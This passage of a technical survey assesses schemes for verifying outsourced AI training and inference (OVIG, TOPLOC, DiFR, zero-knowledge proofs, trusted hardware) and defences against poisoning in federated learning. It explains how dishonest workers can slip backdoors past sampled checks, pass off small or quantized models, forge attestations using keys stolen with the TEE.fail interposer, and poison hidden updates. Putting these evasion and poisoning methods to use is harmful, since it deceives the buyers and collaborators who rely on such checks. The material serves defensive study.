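| DistilBERT, A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, larger A100 | 98% | 126% |

Two trainers who each take 67 percent longer use 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run. That is a large overhead, but Arun and colleagues estimate that a zero-knowledge proof requires at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it proves. They cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 125 million weights.

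The 2025 version of RepOps worked only on a single graphics card and with 32-bit numbers. Developers train large models on many cards, often with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Hardware follows a common rounding standard less consistently with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. Arun and colleagues left training on several cards to future work. Until someone solves that problem, exact replay can't check the most expensive training runs.

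### A better tolerance

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tolerance but changes what the verifier measures. Its protocol is for fine-tuning, in which a customer pays someone to train an existing model further. Before the work starts, the customer publishes the initial model, the data, the random seeds and the tolerance. The trainer saves a checkpoint at the end of each interval and commits to all of them. A later random value determines which intervals a committee will repeat.

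OVIG compares gradients instead of weights, which the 2021 protocol uses. The committee repeats a training interval, then calculates the gradient at its own final weights and at the trainer's, using the same batch of examples. It checks the whole spread of differences between the two gradients, requiring, for instance, that half be below one limit and 90 percent below another. This makes it harder to hide a large change to a few weights, which a single overall distance could miss.

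Su and colleagues set the limits by repeating honest training on ten kinds of graphics card, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They tripled the limits for the attack tests as a safety margin. Even without the margin, the check rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps. When they reused limits from one dataset on another, the check wrongly rejected up to 1.1 percent of intervals.

The tests included trainers who skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, calculated with less precision than promised or altered the input, and the check caught all of them. Su and colleagues also simulated an adaptive attacker who knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the limits allowed. They targeted the examples on which the model was least certain, which should be the easiest to change. Without a check, the attack changed 86 percent of the targeted answers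 in a language model and all of them in two classifiers, but with OVIG it changed none.

For comparison, they ran the same attack against a check on the distance between weights, like the one in the 2021 protocol. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that the attacker changed.

| Steps per interval | Weights: Qwen3-4B (language model) | Weights: BERT (text classifier) | Weights: ResNet (image classifier) | OVIG: all three |
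|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 13 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 400 | 31 | 11 | 100 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 11 | 100 | 0 |

The older check became weaker as the intervals between checkpoints grew, because its tolerance had to grow with them. OVIG's resistance to forgery at 2,000-step intervals also saves storage, because checkpoints can be saved less often. In an example with a million steps, saving a checkpoint after every step would take about 90 tebibytes, while saving one every 2,000 steps takes 46 gibibytes.

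Su and colleagues report that checking 5 percent of the intervals adds 14.3 percent to the computation. This seems low for a committee of five, whose members would together repeat a quarter of the steps, unless repeating a step takes much less computation than running it the first time.

The zero success rate also warrants some caution. OVIG's own developers measured it against one family of adaptive attacks, and the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked nearly perfect in their developers' tests. OVIG's limits may not hold after large changes to the model or hardware, and the protocol needs an honest majority on the committee. Verifiers must also be able to see the customer's data, which would rule out many medical and financial uses.

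More importantly, the zero applies only to intervals that the committee repeats. In another of Su and colleagues' tests, interfering with 100 of 10,000 steps was enough to change each of the ten answers the attacker chose. The image classifier's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent, so a customer who tested only the finished model would probably not notice. Those 100 steps could fit inside a single interval of 2,000 steps, and a committee that repeats 5 percent of intervals would miss that interval 95 percent of the time.

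OVIG relies on a deposit to deter such a trainer. For the million-step example, Su and colleagues recommend about $493 if the committee repeats 5 percent of the intervals and $256 if it repeats 10 percent. Their published deposits all equal about $24 divided by the share of intervals checked, plus the committee's fee, which suggests they assume that cheating in one interval gains the trainer about $24. If a backdoor in one interval were worth $10,000, the earlier formula would require a deposit of about $190,000, less the payment for the job. The customer could avoid this risk by having every interval repeated, but that would cost about as much as training the model again.

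## Checking outputs from strangers' computers: TOPLOC and secure hardware

A buyer who pays for answers from a particular language model receives only text. A worker can save money by running a smaller model or a quantized copy of the requested model, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit original and often gives similar answers, so the buyer may never notice.

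Poor service can be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, an openly available model. Some scored only 61 to 72 percent for similarity to a reference version, on a coarse measure of tool use. Anthropic took weeks to notice a bug in its own service that made answers worse.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on other people's computers, had to deal with untrusted answers in 2025 when it trained INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion weights. The model attempted many mathematics and programming problems, a program graded the attempts, and the trainer adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 problems. Outside computers generated all the attempts, which took about 4.5 times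 as much computation as the training itself.

Training and checking stayed on trusted machines. If the checks had missed a worker that used a model that needed less compute, the worker would have collected its reward and its attempts would have gone into the training data.

### How TOPLOC makes a fingerprint

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another, and uses the last list to choose the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, the last list has 4,096 numbers. Different models produce very different lists from the same text, so TOPLOC, Prime Intellect's main check, uses part of the last list as a fingerprint:

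1. As the worker generates an answer, it takes the last list at every 32nd token and picks out the 128 numbers furthest from zero.
2. It compresses their positions and values into 258 bytes and sends this fingerprint with the answer.
3. The verifier runs the question and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest numbers in its own lists.
4. It compares the two sets and accepts the answer if the differences stay within fixed limits.

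*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. Computers store such numbers in a form of scientific notation. In 6.02 × 10²³, for example, 23 is the exponent and 6.02 is the mantissa. Across 2,000 test queries, the exponents matched exactly for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest numbers, but for only 91.5 percent of all 4,096.

The compression relies on the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose position 1 holds the value 3 and position 2 holds the value 5. The line y = 2x + 1 passes through both, so the worker can send the coefficients 2 and 1 instead of two positions and two values. A verifier whose large numbers are in the same positions puts x = 1 and x = 2 into the formula and recovers 3 and 5. If one of its large numbers is at position 4 instead, the formula gives 9, which probably won't match the value the verifier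 has there.

With 128 points, the line becomes a curve with 128 coefficients of two bytes each. TOPLOC calculates with remainders of whole numbers, so the compression adds no rounding errors. The last two bytes of the fingerprint record the divisor. The fingerprint takes about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for the full list. For 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the full lists would fill 6.7 terabytes and the fingerprints about 3.3 gigabytes. Making the fingerprints slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by roughly 1 percent.

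Checking a model's output takes less time than generating it. A worker has to produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it, while a verifier already has the whole text and can process every token at once. Jaghouar and colleagues say this makes checking up to 100 times faster, although Karvonen and colleagues estimate that processing tokens together handles only three to five times as many per second in practice. INTELLECT-2's validators also checked only a random part of what workers submitted, and usually finished within a minute.

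### Setting the limits

Like proof-of-learning, TOPLOC needs a tolerance. Its verifier counts how many of the 128 exponents differ and, where they agree, measures how far apart the mantissas are. For 16-bit models, the table shows the highest number of differing exponents in the tests for honest workers and the lowest for each kind of cheating.

| Run | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
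| Honest worker | 28 |
| *Limit* | *38* |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | 95 |
| Different model | 125 |

The honest runs covered two types of graphics card, different numbers of cards, and three versions of the software for one of the model's main operations. The substitution tests used four models ranging from 8 to 70 billion weights.

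Lower precision shows up in the mantissas. When the buyer asked for 32-bit calculation and the worker used 16-bit, all 128 exponents sometimes matched, but the average mantissa difference was at least 27,892, above the limit of 256.

Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they chose the limits after examining the honest runs and the precision test, so those results aren't independent evidence. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is more reassuring. A bigger problem is that the precision test didn't cover replacing a 16-bit model with an 8-bit or 4-bit copy, which is the most tempting cheat because few buyers ask for 32-bit calculation. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs, and suspect that TOPLOC can distinguish them reliably only when worker and verifier use the same hardware and software.

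Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect small changes such as quantization. The fingerprints do contain enough information to detect quantization, since a classifier trained on them separately for each model recognized 4-bit copies from a few tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues' claim that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models therefore seems too strong for the published thresholds.

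### A genuine fingerprint for the wrong text

A worker can also have a small model write the answer and then run the large model once over the finished text. The verifier will reproduce the resulting fingerprint, because both ran the right model on the same text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. Processing finished text costs less than generating it, which keeps verification affordable but helps the cheating worker just as much. If generating the answer with the small model costs a tenth as much as with the large one, and the single pass costs a quarter as much, the worker saves 65 percent.

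INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token in the answer. When the large model generated the answer itself, most of these probabilities are close to 1. A small model's text also contains a cluster of tokens with probabilities near 0.

Another check targeted workers who cut answers short to save compute. An answer had to either reach the maximum length or finish with the model's end marker, and the model had to give that marker a probability above 10 percent. This published limit leaves some room for cheating, because a worker can stop every time at points where the model would stop only 15 percent of the time, and still pass.

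Workers might also have chosen easy problems, or ones they had already solved. The protocol prevented this by calculating each worker's problems from its address, the training step and the number of batches it had already submitted. Anyone could repeat the calculation, and a worker couldn't skip a hard batch to get an easier one in the same step.

Validators checked that the rewards workers reported were within set bounds, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't list regrading the answers among the checks. A worker could apparently have reported a wrong answer as correct. Regrading a sample would have taken little compute, at least for mathematics, where the grader only compares the answer with a known solution.

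If an answer failed one of these random checks, the worker lost its stake and its place in the pool.

### Making random choices repeatable

Karvonen and colleagues found a more direct way to check who chose the tokens. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and software generates the randomness from a seed. If the buyer sets the seed, the verifier can predict nearly every token an honest worker will produce.

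In the most common method, the model gives each possible token a score ℓ, and the software adds a random number g multiplied by the temperature T, a setting that controls how much chance affects the result. The token with the highest total wins. Karvonen and colleagues' check, Token-DiFR, compares the total for the verifier's choice v with the total for the worker's choice w:

gap = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ_w + T·g_w)

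If the verifier's totals are 5.30 for "Lyon", 5.28 for "Paris" and 2.30 for "Nice", a worker that returned "Lyon" has a gap of zero. Returning "Paris" gives a gap of 0.02, which rounding could easily explain, and returning "Nice" gives a suspicious gap of 3. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens because a single gap is weak evidence.

Token-DiFR requires the worker to send only the answer. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method separated 4-bit copies from honest 16-bit models almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, in which the worker keeps the model at full precision but stores its cache of earlier tokens in 8 bits. A small model's text should also fail the check, since its tokens would often differ from those the seed selects from the large model.

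The result depends on which setups count as honest. For one Qwen model, the standard software package and a popular alternative differed about as much as full precision and the 8-bit notes did. Karvonen and colleagues left the alternative out of their main baseline. Even then, differences between graphics cards kept the simple average from detecting the smallest deviations, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The verifier could detect these deviations when it used the same setup as the worker or gave more weight to rare large gaps.

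Token-DiFR also requires the seller to accept the buyer's seed and disclose how it picks tokens. A buyer can avoid both requirements by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness. But a dishonest seller could then run the right model only for those requests.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random formula that the worker and the verifier share. It detected 4-bit copies of a model from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it checks the model's calculation but not the choice of tokens.

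Other designers have tried to shrink the tolerance or remove it. Allen and colleagues describe TAO, a protocol that sets a separate limit for each operation inside the model, based on how much that operation's results vary between machines whose operators are honest. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a way to remove the tolerance by making every run identical to the last bit, as Gensyn's RepOps does for training. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because sellers use different hardware and software.

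### Workers who have read the rule

Researchers have tested some of these checks against attackers who adapt to them. Karvonen and colleagues tested a simple check that measures how unlikely the worker's tokens are, on average, under the correct model. When a worker running a quantized model adjusted the temperature until this average looked normal, the check did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still caught the worker, but the attack was designed to evade the simpler check, so the result doesn't show how Token-DiFR would perform against an attack designed for it. INTELLECT-2's token check uses the full distribution of probabilities rather than the average, which should make it harder to evade this way.

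*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) tested TOPLOC against tailored attacks that altered the prompt or added noise inside the model. TOPLOC detected 82.59 percent of them. It did very well on the taco instruction from its own designers' tests and worse on changes that barely affected the last layer's numbers. Baser and colleagues' own method detected 96.02 percent, but they had an obvious interest in finding weaknesses in TOPLOC, its closest rival.

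In their method, the worker commits to the activations of every layer, and the verifier then recomputes some of the numbers in a few layers. Checking the most influential layers would seem sensible, but a worker who knew the rule could cheat in the others. The verifier therefore sometimes draws layers at random after the worker has committed. If it picks a layer with probability p, a share ρ of that layer's numbers is wrong and it checks k of them, the chance of catching the worker is at least

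p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

With p = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and k = 20, this is 44 percent.

The tolerance is more dangerous when the worker wants to do damage rather than save money. In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested sabotage in networks that split one model among several workers. In the main experiments, neither TOPLOC nor Activation-DiFR identified the saboteur, even though the saboteur didn't know how the checks worked.

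### Buyers who can't run the model

TOPLOC and DiFR require the model's weights and hardware that can run it. Other buyers can only ask questions and compare the answers with those from a source they trust. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried this with a small Qwen model and a 4-bit copy. With the best type of question, 42 percent of the copy's answers gave it away. If the seller uses the copy for a share ε of requests and each such answer reveals it with probability q, the number of questions needed is

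m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the cheat. For ε = 0.1, q = 0.42 and δ = 0.05, about 72 questions are enough. With a less suitable type of question, q fell to 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

Closely related models are the hardest to tell apart. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested for sellers who replaced a tenth of a Qwen model's answers with answers from its previous release. With 200 requests, it detected the substitution 33 percent of the time on one set of prompts and 69 percent on another. With 400 requests, the rates rose to 62 and 93 percent. But when the old release ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers at default settings, the detection rate never exceeded 7 percent.

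A test that misses most individual substitutions can still catch a dishonest seller over many requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) allows one false alarm per 100,000 honest requests. At that setting, it detects 1.3 to 10.3 percent of answers from 8-bit copies of a model. Even at 1.3 percent, auditing 229 requests gives a 95 percent chance of catching a seller who always uses the copy. If the seller uses it for a tenth of requests, the auditor needs to check about 2,300 for the same chance.

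All of this assumes that the seller can't recognize an audit. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers sellers who know the published audit questions and send only those to the real model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) applies Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that the seller knows the auditor's method and the kinds of questions the auditor asks, but not the exact questions. Auditors can therefore publish their method but keep each round's questions secret until they have the answers.

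### Attestation and TEE.fail

Secure hardware lets a buyer check the machine instead of the answer. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that encrypts what it writes to memory, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or change it. The processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key stored in the processor. The buyer verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public records and checks that the hash matches the expected program. Apple's Private Cloud Compute relies on the same kind of signed hash.

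Attestation would solve several of the earlier problems. The buyer doesn't have to rerun anything or allow for rounding, and if the attested program includes the part that picks tokens, a worker can't substitute a small model's text. The questions also stay private. According to Wombatech (2025), Intel, AMD and Nvidia all say their protection holds even if an attacker controls the core of the server's operating system.

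In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that requires physical access to the server. SecurityWeek explains that the attacker places a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory to record the data passing through. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers built theirs from ordinary electronic parts for under $1,000, and that it works with DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Two other physical attacks had appeared weeks earlier.

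The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Bittensor's validators add a random number to their commitments to avoid the same problem.

The researchers used these patterns to extract cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and from AMD's SEV-SNP, even with an AMD feature meant to hide encrypted data from attackers. In some cases they obtained the attestation keys of fully updated machines that buyers would have trusted. They bypassed Nvidia's protection for graphics cards indirectly. It works together with the protection in the server's main processor, so the researchers could use the stolen attestation keys to run AI programs without any protection while appearing to have it.

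SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a mitigation. A full fix would probably require new processors, because the encryption happens in hardware. The lack of a fix may be acceptable to a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre and worries mostly about remote break-ins. In a decentralized network, workers usually own their machines and can open them at any time, so physical access is normal. Buyers could accept attestations only from data centres they trust, but this would exclude most of the strangers whose computers the network is meant to use.

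### Why a thousand checks don't expose a stolen key

A worker that has extracted an attestation key can use any computer to sign a statement containing the expected software hash, while running different software. The signature is valid because it comes from the right key, so the check will pass no matter how many outsiders repeat it.

A public log wouldn't help much either. Facebook could spot unauthorized certificates for its domains in the logs because it knew it hadn't requested them. Here the key's owner is the forger, so nobody who knows about the forgery has a motive to report it. Manufacturers can revoke a key once they learn it has leaked, but often only the worker will know. Outsiders might become suspicious if one key signed for more work than one machine could do, though a careful worker could stay below that amount.

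An attestation key is small and replaceable, as a secret should be under Kerckhoffs's principle. But the principle applies to secrets whose holders want to keep them hidden, and an attestation key is inside a machine that belongs to the person with the most to gain from extracting it.

Checks on the output remain useful after a key leaks. If verifiers also rerun a random sample of answers, a worker with a stolen key still risks losing its stake by substituting a cheaper model. These checks cannot restore privacy, because a worker can read the buyer's questions without changing the answers.

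### The price of a proof

In a zero-knowledge proof, the worker commits to the model's weights and then proves that running the model with those weights on the question produces the answer. This requires neither a tolerance nor a secret inside the worker's machine. An attacker who knows the whole procedure still can't prove a false result, unless the proof system or its software has a flaw. The worker can also keep the weights hidden, which neither TOPLOC nor DiFR allows.

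However, the proof may cover a slightly different model. Allen and colleagues note that many proof systems replace the usual floating-point numbers with whole or fixed-point numbers, which are easier to prove things about. A buyer would have to accept this converted model as the one it is paying for.

The main obstacle is time. The table shows Baser and colleagues' figures for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, which takes about 10 seconds to answer.

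| Method | Extra time for the worker | Time for the verifier | Graphics memory the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (zero-knowledge proof) | 803 seconds | 3.95 seconds | none |
| TOPLOC | 0.141 seconds | 0.081 seconds | 71 gigabytes |
| TensorCommitments | 0.099 seconds | 0.012 seconds | none |

Ong and colleagues multiplied zkLLM's times by the number of tokens and concluded that a 2,000-token answer would take a total of about 41 days. That figure is probably far too high, because one proof can cover a single pass over the finished text. TOPLOC's verifier also needs to run only one such pass.

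*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to make a zkLLM proof for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and 2.36 seconds to check it. The paper proposes an alternative that checks only a sample of the calculation. The worker commits to all its activations in 5.8 milliseconds, and the verifier checks the sample in 12 milliseconds. This proof is larger than zkLLM's, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and a small error outside the sample can go undetected.

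Full proofs are getting faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving training, reports proving times of 15.7 seconds for a 512-token text with a model of 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds with 13 billion. Proving took only 8.3 times as long for a model 104 times as large. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can work on one proof at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

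Even at the faster rate, proving every answer would have been impractical for INTELLECT-2. At 130.6 seconds per proof, a single prover would need more than six days to prove the 4,096 attempts in one round, which itself took about 22 minutes in the shorter of the two main runs. The real figure would be higher, because INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion weights and its attempts often ran to thousands of tokens. Requiring proofs for a random 1 percent of attempts, after the workers had committed to all of them, would cut the six days to about an hour and a half.

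## Hidden updates in federated learning: privacy against checks for poisoning

The checks on training and on answers need a verifier who can see the data. Hospitals training a shared model on their patients' scans can't allow that, nor can a company improving its phone keyboard with what people type. Federated learning lets participants keep their data and send only model updates. But an update can reveal the data behind it, so participants have reason to hide their updates, and hidden updates are much harder to check for sabotage.

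### One round of training

A round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the participants it has chosen.
2. Each participant trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. Each sends back its update, which is the change in every weight.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts the next round.

Suppose a model has a single weight. Ana's training raises it by 2 units, Ben's by 3 and Carla's by 4, so the server raises it by the average, 3. A real server does this for millions of weights. Projects between organizations typically have tens or hundreds of participants, all of whom take part in every round. Projects on phones may have millions, of whom the server picks a small share each round.

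### What an update reveals

In the simplest case, an attacker can calculate a training example from an update. A neuron in the model's first layer multiplies each input x by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more adjustable number, the bias. When the model takes one training step on one example, the gradient for each weight is e·x, where e is how fast the error changes with the neuron's output. The gradient for the bias is e, so dividing a weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives x. If the gradients for two pixels' weights are 0.10 and 0.45 and the gradient for the bias is 0.50, the pixels were 0.2 and 0.9.

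Participants usually train on batches, so each gradient combines many examples. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) traces how attacks developed. Early attacks started with a made-up input and label and adjusted both until they produced the observed gradient. Later attacks recover large batches, combine information leaked over several training rounds and reconstruct text.

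*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) has the strongest recent result. Its attack uses an idea from codes that repair lost data. An attacker who has image A, the mixture A + B and the mixture B + C can subtract A from the first mixture to get B, then subtract B from the second to get C. An attacker who merely observed one honest round recovered 94 to 100 percent of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. Earlier attacks of this kind recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the model's weights.

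*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found, more reassuringly, that models became harder to attack as they approached the complexity of real products. Attacks failed on three object detectors in ordinary training, and one of them became vulnerable only when participants trained it in a mode meant for running the model.

These results concern different attacks. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi calculate the images directly and assume that each participant sends the gradient from a single step, while the 2025 study tested attacks that search for matching images. A hospital can't know which attack it will face, or what attacks will exist in five years, so it has good reason to hide its updates even if most attacks would fail today.

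### How the masks cancel

Secure aggregation reveals the sum of the updates to the server but hides each individual update. In the usual design, every pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds it to their update and the other subtracts it from theirs, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

Suppose Ana and Ben share the mask 500, Ana and Carla share 200, and Ben and Carla share 700. They keep only the remainder after dividing by 1,000, so a masked update can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

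| | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | + 500 + 200 | 702 |
| Ben | 3 | − 500 + 700 | 203 |
| Carla | 4 | − 200 − 700 | 104 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 1,009, which leaves 9 |

The server gets a total of 9 and an average of 3. It can't work out Ana's update from 702, because any update could have produced that number with different masks.

For a real model, each pair of participants shares a short secret key and uses it to generate a mask for every weight. Doing this for every pair would be a lot of work with many participants, so in one protocol that *Armadillo* (2025) describes, each participant shares masks with only a few others. The number of others grows with the logarithm of the total number of participants.

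If Ben's phone loses its connection before he sends anything, the masks he shares with Ana and Carla don't cancel. Ana's 702 and Carla's 104 add up to 806, although their updates add up to 6. Participants therefore give one another pieces of their keys in advance, so that a large enough group can help the server remove the leftover masks.

Secure aggregation has limits even when everyone follows the protocol. Ana and Carla can together subtract their updates from the total and learn Ben's, so his privacy depends on other honest participants contributing to the total. The total itself can also expose training data. For models with a common type of first layer, *SRATTA* (2023) recovered training examples from combined models alone and grouped those from the same participant.

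### One participant spoils the total

A dishonest participant can poison the model by training on false data or sending a made-up update. It may want to ruin the model's accuracy or plant a backdoor that affects only certain inputs.

Suppose Carla multiplies her update by 100, making it 400. After masking it, she sends 500. The server receives 702, 203 and 500, which add up to 1,405 and leave 405. The weight rises by 135 instead of 3.

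The server can see that 405 is a strange total, but 500 looks no more suspicious than 702. It can discard the round, but Carla can repeat the attack in the next one and stop the training. If she had submitted 10, the average would have risen from 3 to 5, and the server might not have noticed anything.

A server that sees each update has several defences, known as robust combining rules. One is to take the median of the updates for each weight. The median of 2, 3 and 400 is 3, so Carla's exaggeration achieves nothing. Another is norm clipping, which limits the length, or norm, of each update. For an update u with numbers u₁, u₂ and so on, the norm is

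‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

If the norm of an update u exceeds a bound B, the server multiplies the whole update by B/‖u‖. With a bound of 5, Carla's 400 becomes 5 and the average is 3.33.

Neither the median nor clipping works when the server sees only the sum of the updates. The updates 2, 3 and 400 have the same sum as 135, 135 and 135, but their median is 3 rather than 135, so the server can't work out the median from the sum. It also can't clip one update inside a sum. It can ask participants to clip their own updates, but an attacker won't comply. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) points out that robust aggregation rules generally assume access to raw or lightly processed updates.

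One compromise is to show the server the totals of small overlapping groups. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions FedGT, a method that uses this idea, known as group testing. Suppose a fourth participant, Dan, joins and the server sees the totals for Ana and Ben, Carla and Dan, Ana and Carla, and Ben and Dan. If only the two totals that include Carla look wrong, she is probably the culprit. The server can't work out anyone's update from these four totals, but it can work out the difference between Ben's and Carla's, which the total for all four would have hidden.

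Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. In CIFAR-10 tests in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), accuracy without an attack was 86.54 percent with plain averaging and 82.38 percent with the median. Robust rules may also weaken privacy. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) found that several of them made it easier for a passive listener to reconstruct training data. One of these rules, Krum, keeps the single update closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. This probably makes reconstruction easier because anyone who subtracts the old model from the new one gets one participant's update.

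A poisoned update also does not have to stand out. Suppose eight honest participants submit the numbers 1 to 8, which have a median of 4.5. If two attackers both submit 1, the median falls to 3.5. Submitting minus a million would lower it no further, and 1 is a value that an honest participant also submitted. Small shifts like this can do serious damage if attackers repeat them for many weights over hundreds of rounds.

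### Does it help to hide the rule?

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) observes that a provider may publish its rule for combining updates to earn participants' trust, which also reveals the rule to attackers. In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured how much knowing the rule helps attackers.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, 50 participants trained an image classifier and ten of them tried to ruin it. Some attackers knew the rule for combining updates, some saw the honest participants' updates, some had both advantages and some had neither. Attackers who couldn't see the honest updates estimated them from their own data. Most rules reject updates that are far from the others, so attackers who didn't know the rule kept their updates about as close to the honest ones as those were to one another.

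The table gives the accuracy (in percent) without an attack and the percentage points lost to the strongest attack of each type. Multi-Krum selects several updates by Krum's method and averages them. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Adaptive averaging discards updates that point in an unusual direction.

| Rule | No attack | Knows rule and updates | Knows rule | Knows updates | Knows neither |
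|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5 | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| Adaptive averaging | 66.8 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 22.2 |

Attackers who knew the rule gained at most 1.8 points from also seeing the honest updates, probably because their own data resembled everyone else's. Seeing the updates helped more when participants' data differed. With handwriting from 3,400 people and the median rule, the model lost 30.2 points to attackers who knew the rule and saw the honest updates, and 18.2 to attackers who knew only the rule.

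Hiding everything helped some rules much more than others. The median lost 1.4 points more to fully informed attackers than to those who knew nothing, while Krum lost 13.4 more. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that Krum keeps a single update, so a well-informed attacker can adjust its own update until Krum selects it. Their table shows an even larger gap of 24.8 points for adaptive averaging, although they write that the difference was much smaller for every rule except Krum.

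Keeping the rule secret can preserve more accuracy, but it can also leave the model worse off if attackers discover the rule. Adaptive averaging leaves the model with an accuracy of 44.6 percent against attackers who know nothing, but 19.8 percent if they discover that it is the rule in use. Multi-Krum, the best of the five rules against fully informed attackers, leaves 30.8 percent.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed a new rule, which finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates furthest along it. With this rule, the model lost at most 6.1 points on the same task, even under an attack they built specifically against the rule. A better rule that everyone could read therefore protected the model more than hiding any of the old ones did, although others might find a stronger attack than the one the rule's own designers built.

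Later attackers have needed even less information. Mouri and colleagues tested attackers who knew neither the aggregation rule nor anyone else's updates and didn't communicate with one another. They used only their own data and the models the server sends to everyone. With a fifth of the participants dishonest, the attack lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 26 points under the median and 51 under the trimmed mean. An older attack designed for a known rule sometimes did better against Multi-Krum, so knowing the rule still helped somewhat.

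*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) likewise found that attackers could adapt from round to round without access to the rule. So hiding the rule seems to offer little lasting protection, especially because participants receive a new model every round and can see how it changed.

Some defences did hold up. The FLTrust rule lost less than 9 points to Mouri and colleagues' main attack in all eight test settings. Its server trains on a small trusted dataset and rejects updates that point away from the server's own update. Mouri and colleagues object that the server in federated learning isn't supposed to hold participants' data, though some operators could probably collect a small dataset elsewhere. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports that its rule nullified many existing attacks with little loss of accuracy, but attackers have had less time to adapt to it.

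All these experiments may exaggerate the danger to large systems. In a system of a million phones, a fifth is 200,000, and few attackers could control that many. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argued that the effect of poisoning on deployed systems was not well understood. Attackers also do less harm when the server picks only some participants each round. In the 2021 tests, choosing 10 of the 50 participants each round cut the trimmed mean's loss from 45.8 points to 14.0.

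### Proving that a hidden update is small

A server can enforce a bound without seeing the updates if each participant supplies a zero-knowledge proof that its own update is within the bound. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built a system of this kind on top of secure aggregation. It relies on commitments that anyone can add together. To commit to a number u, a participant picks a random r and publishes

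C = gᵘhʳ

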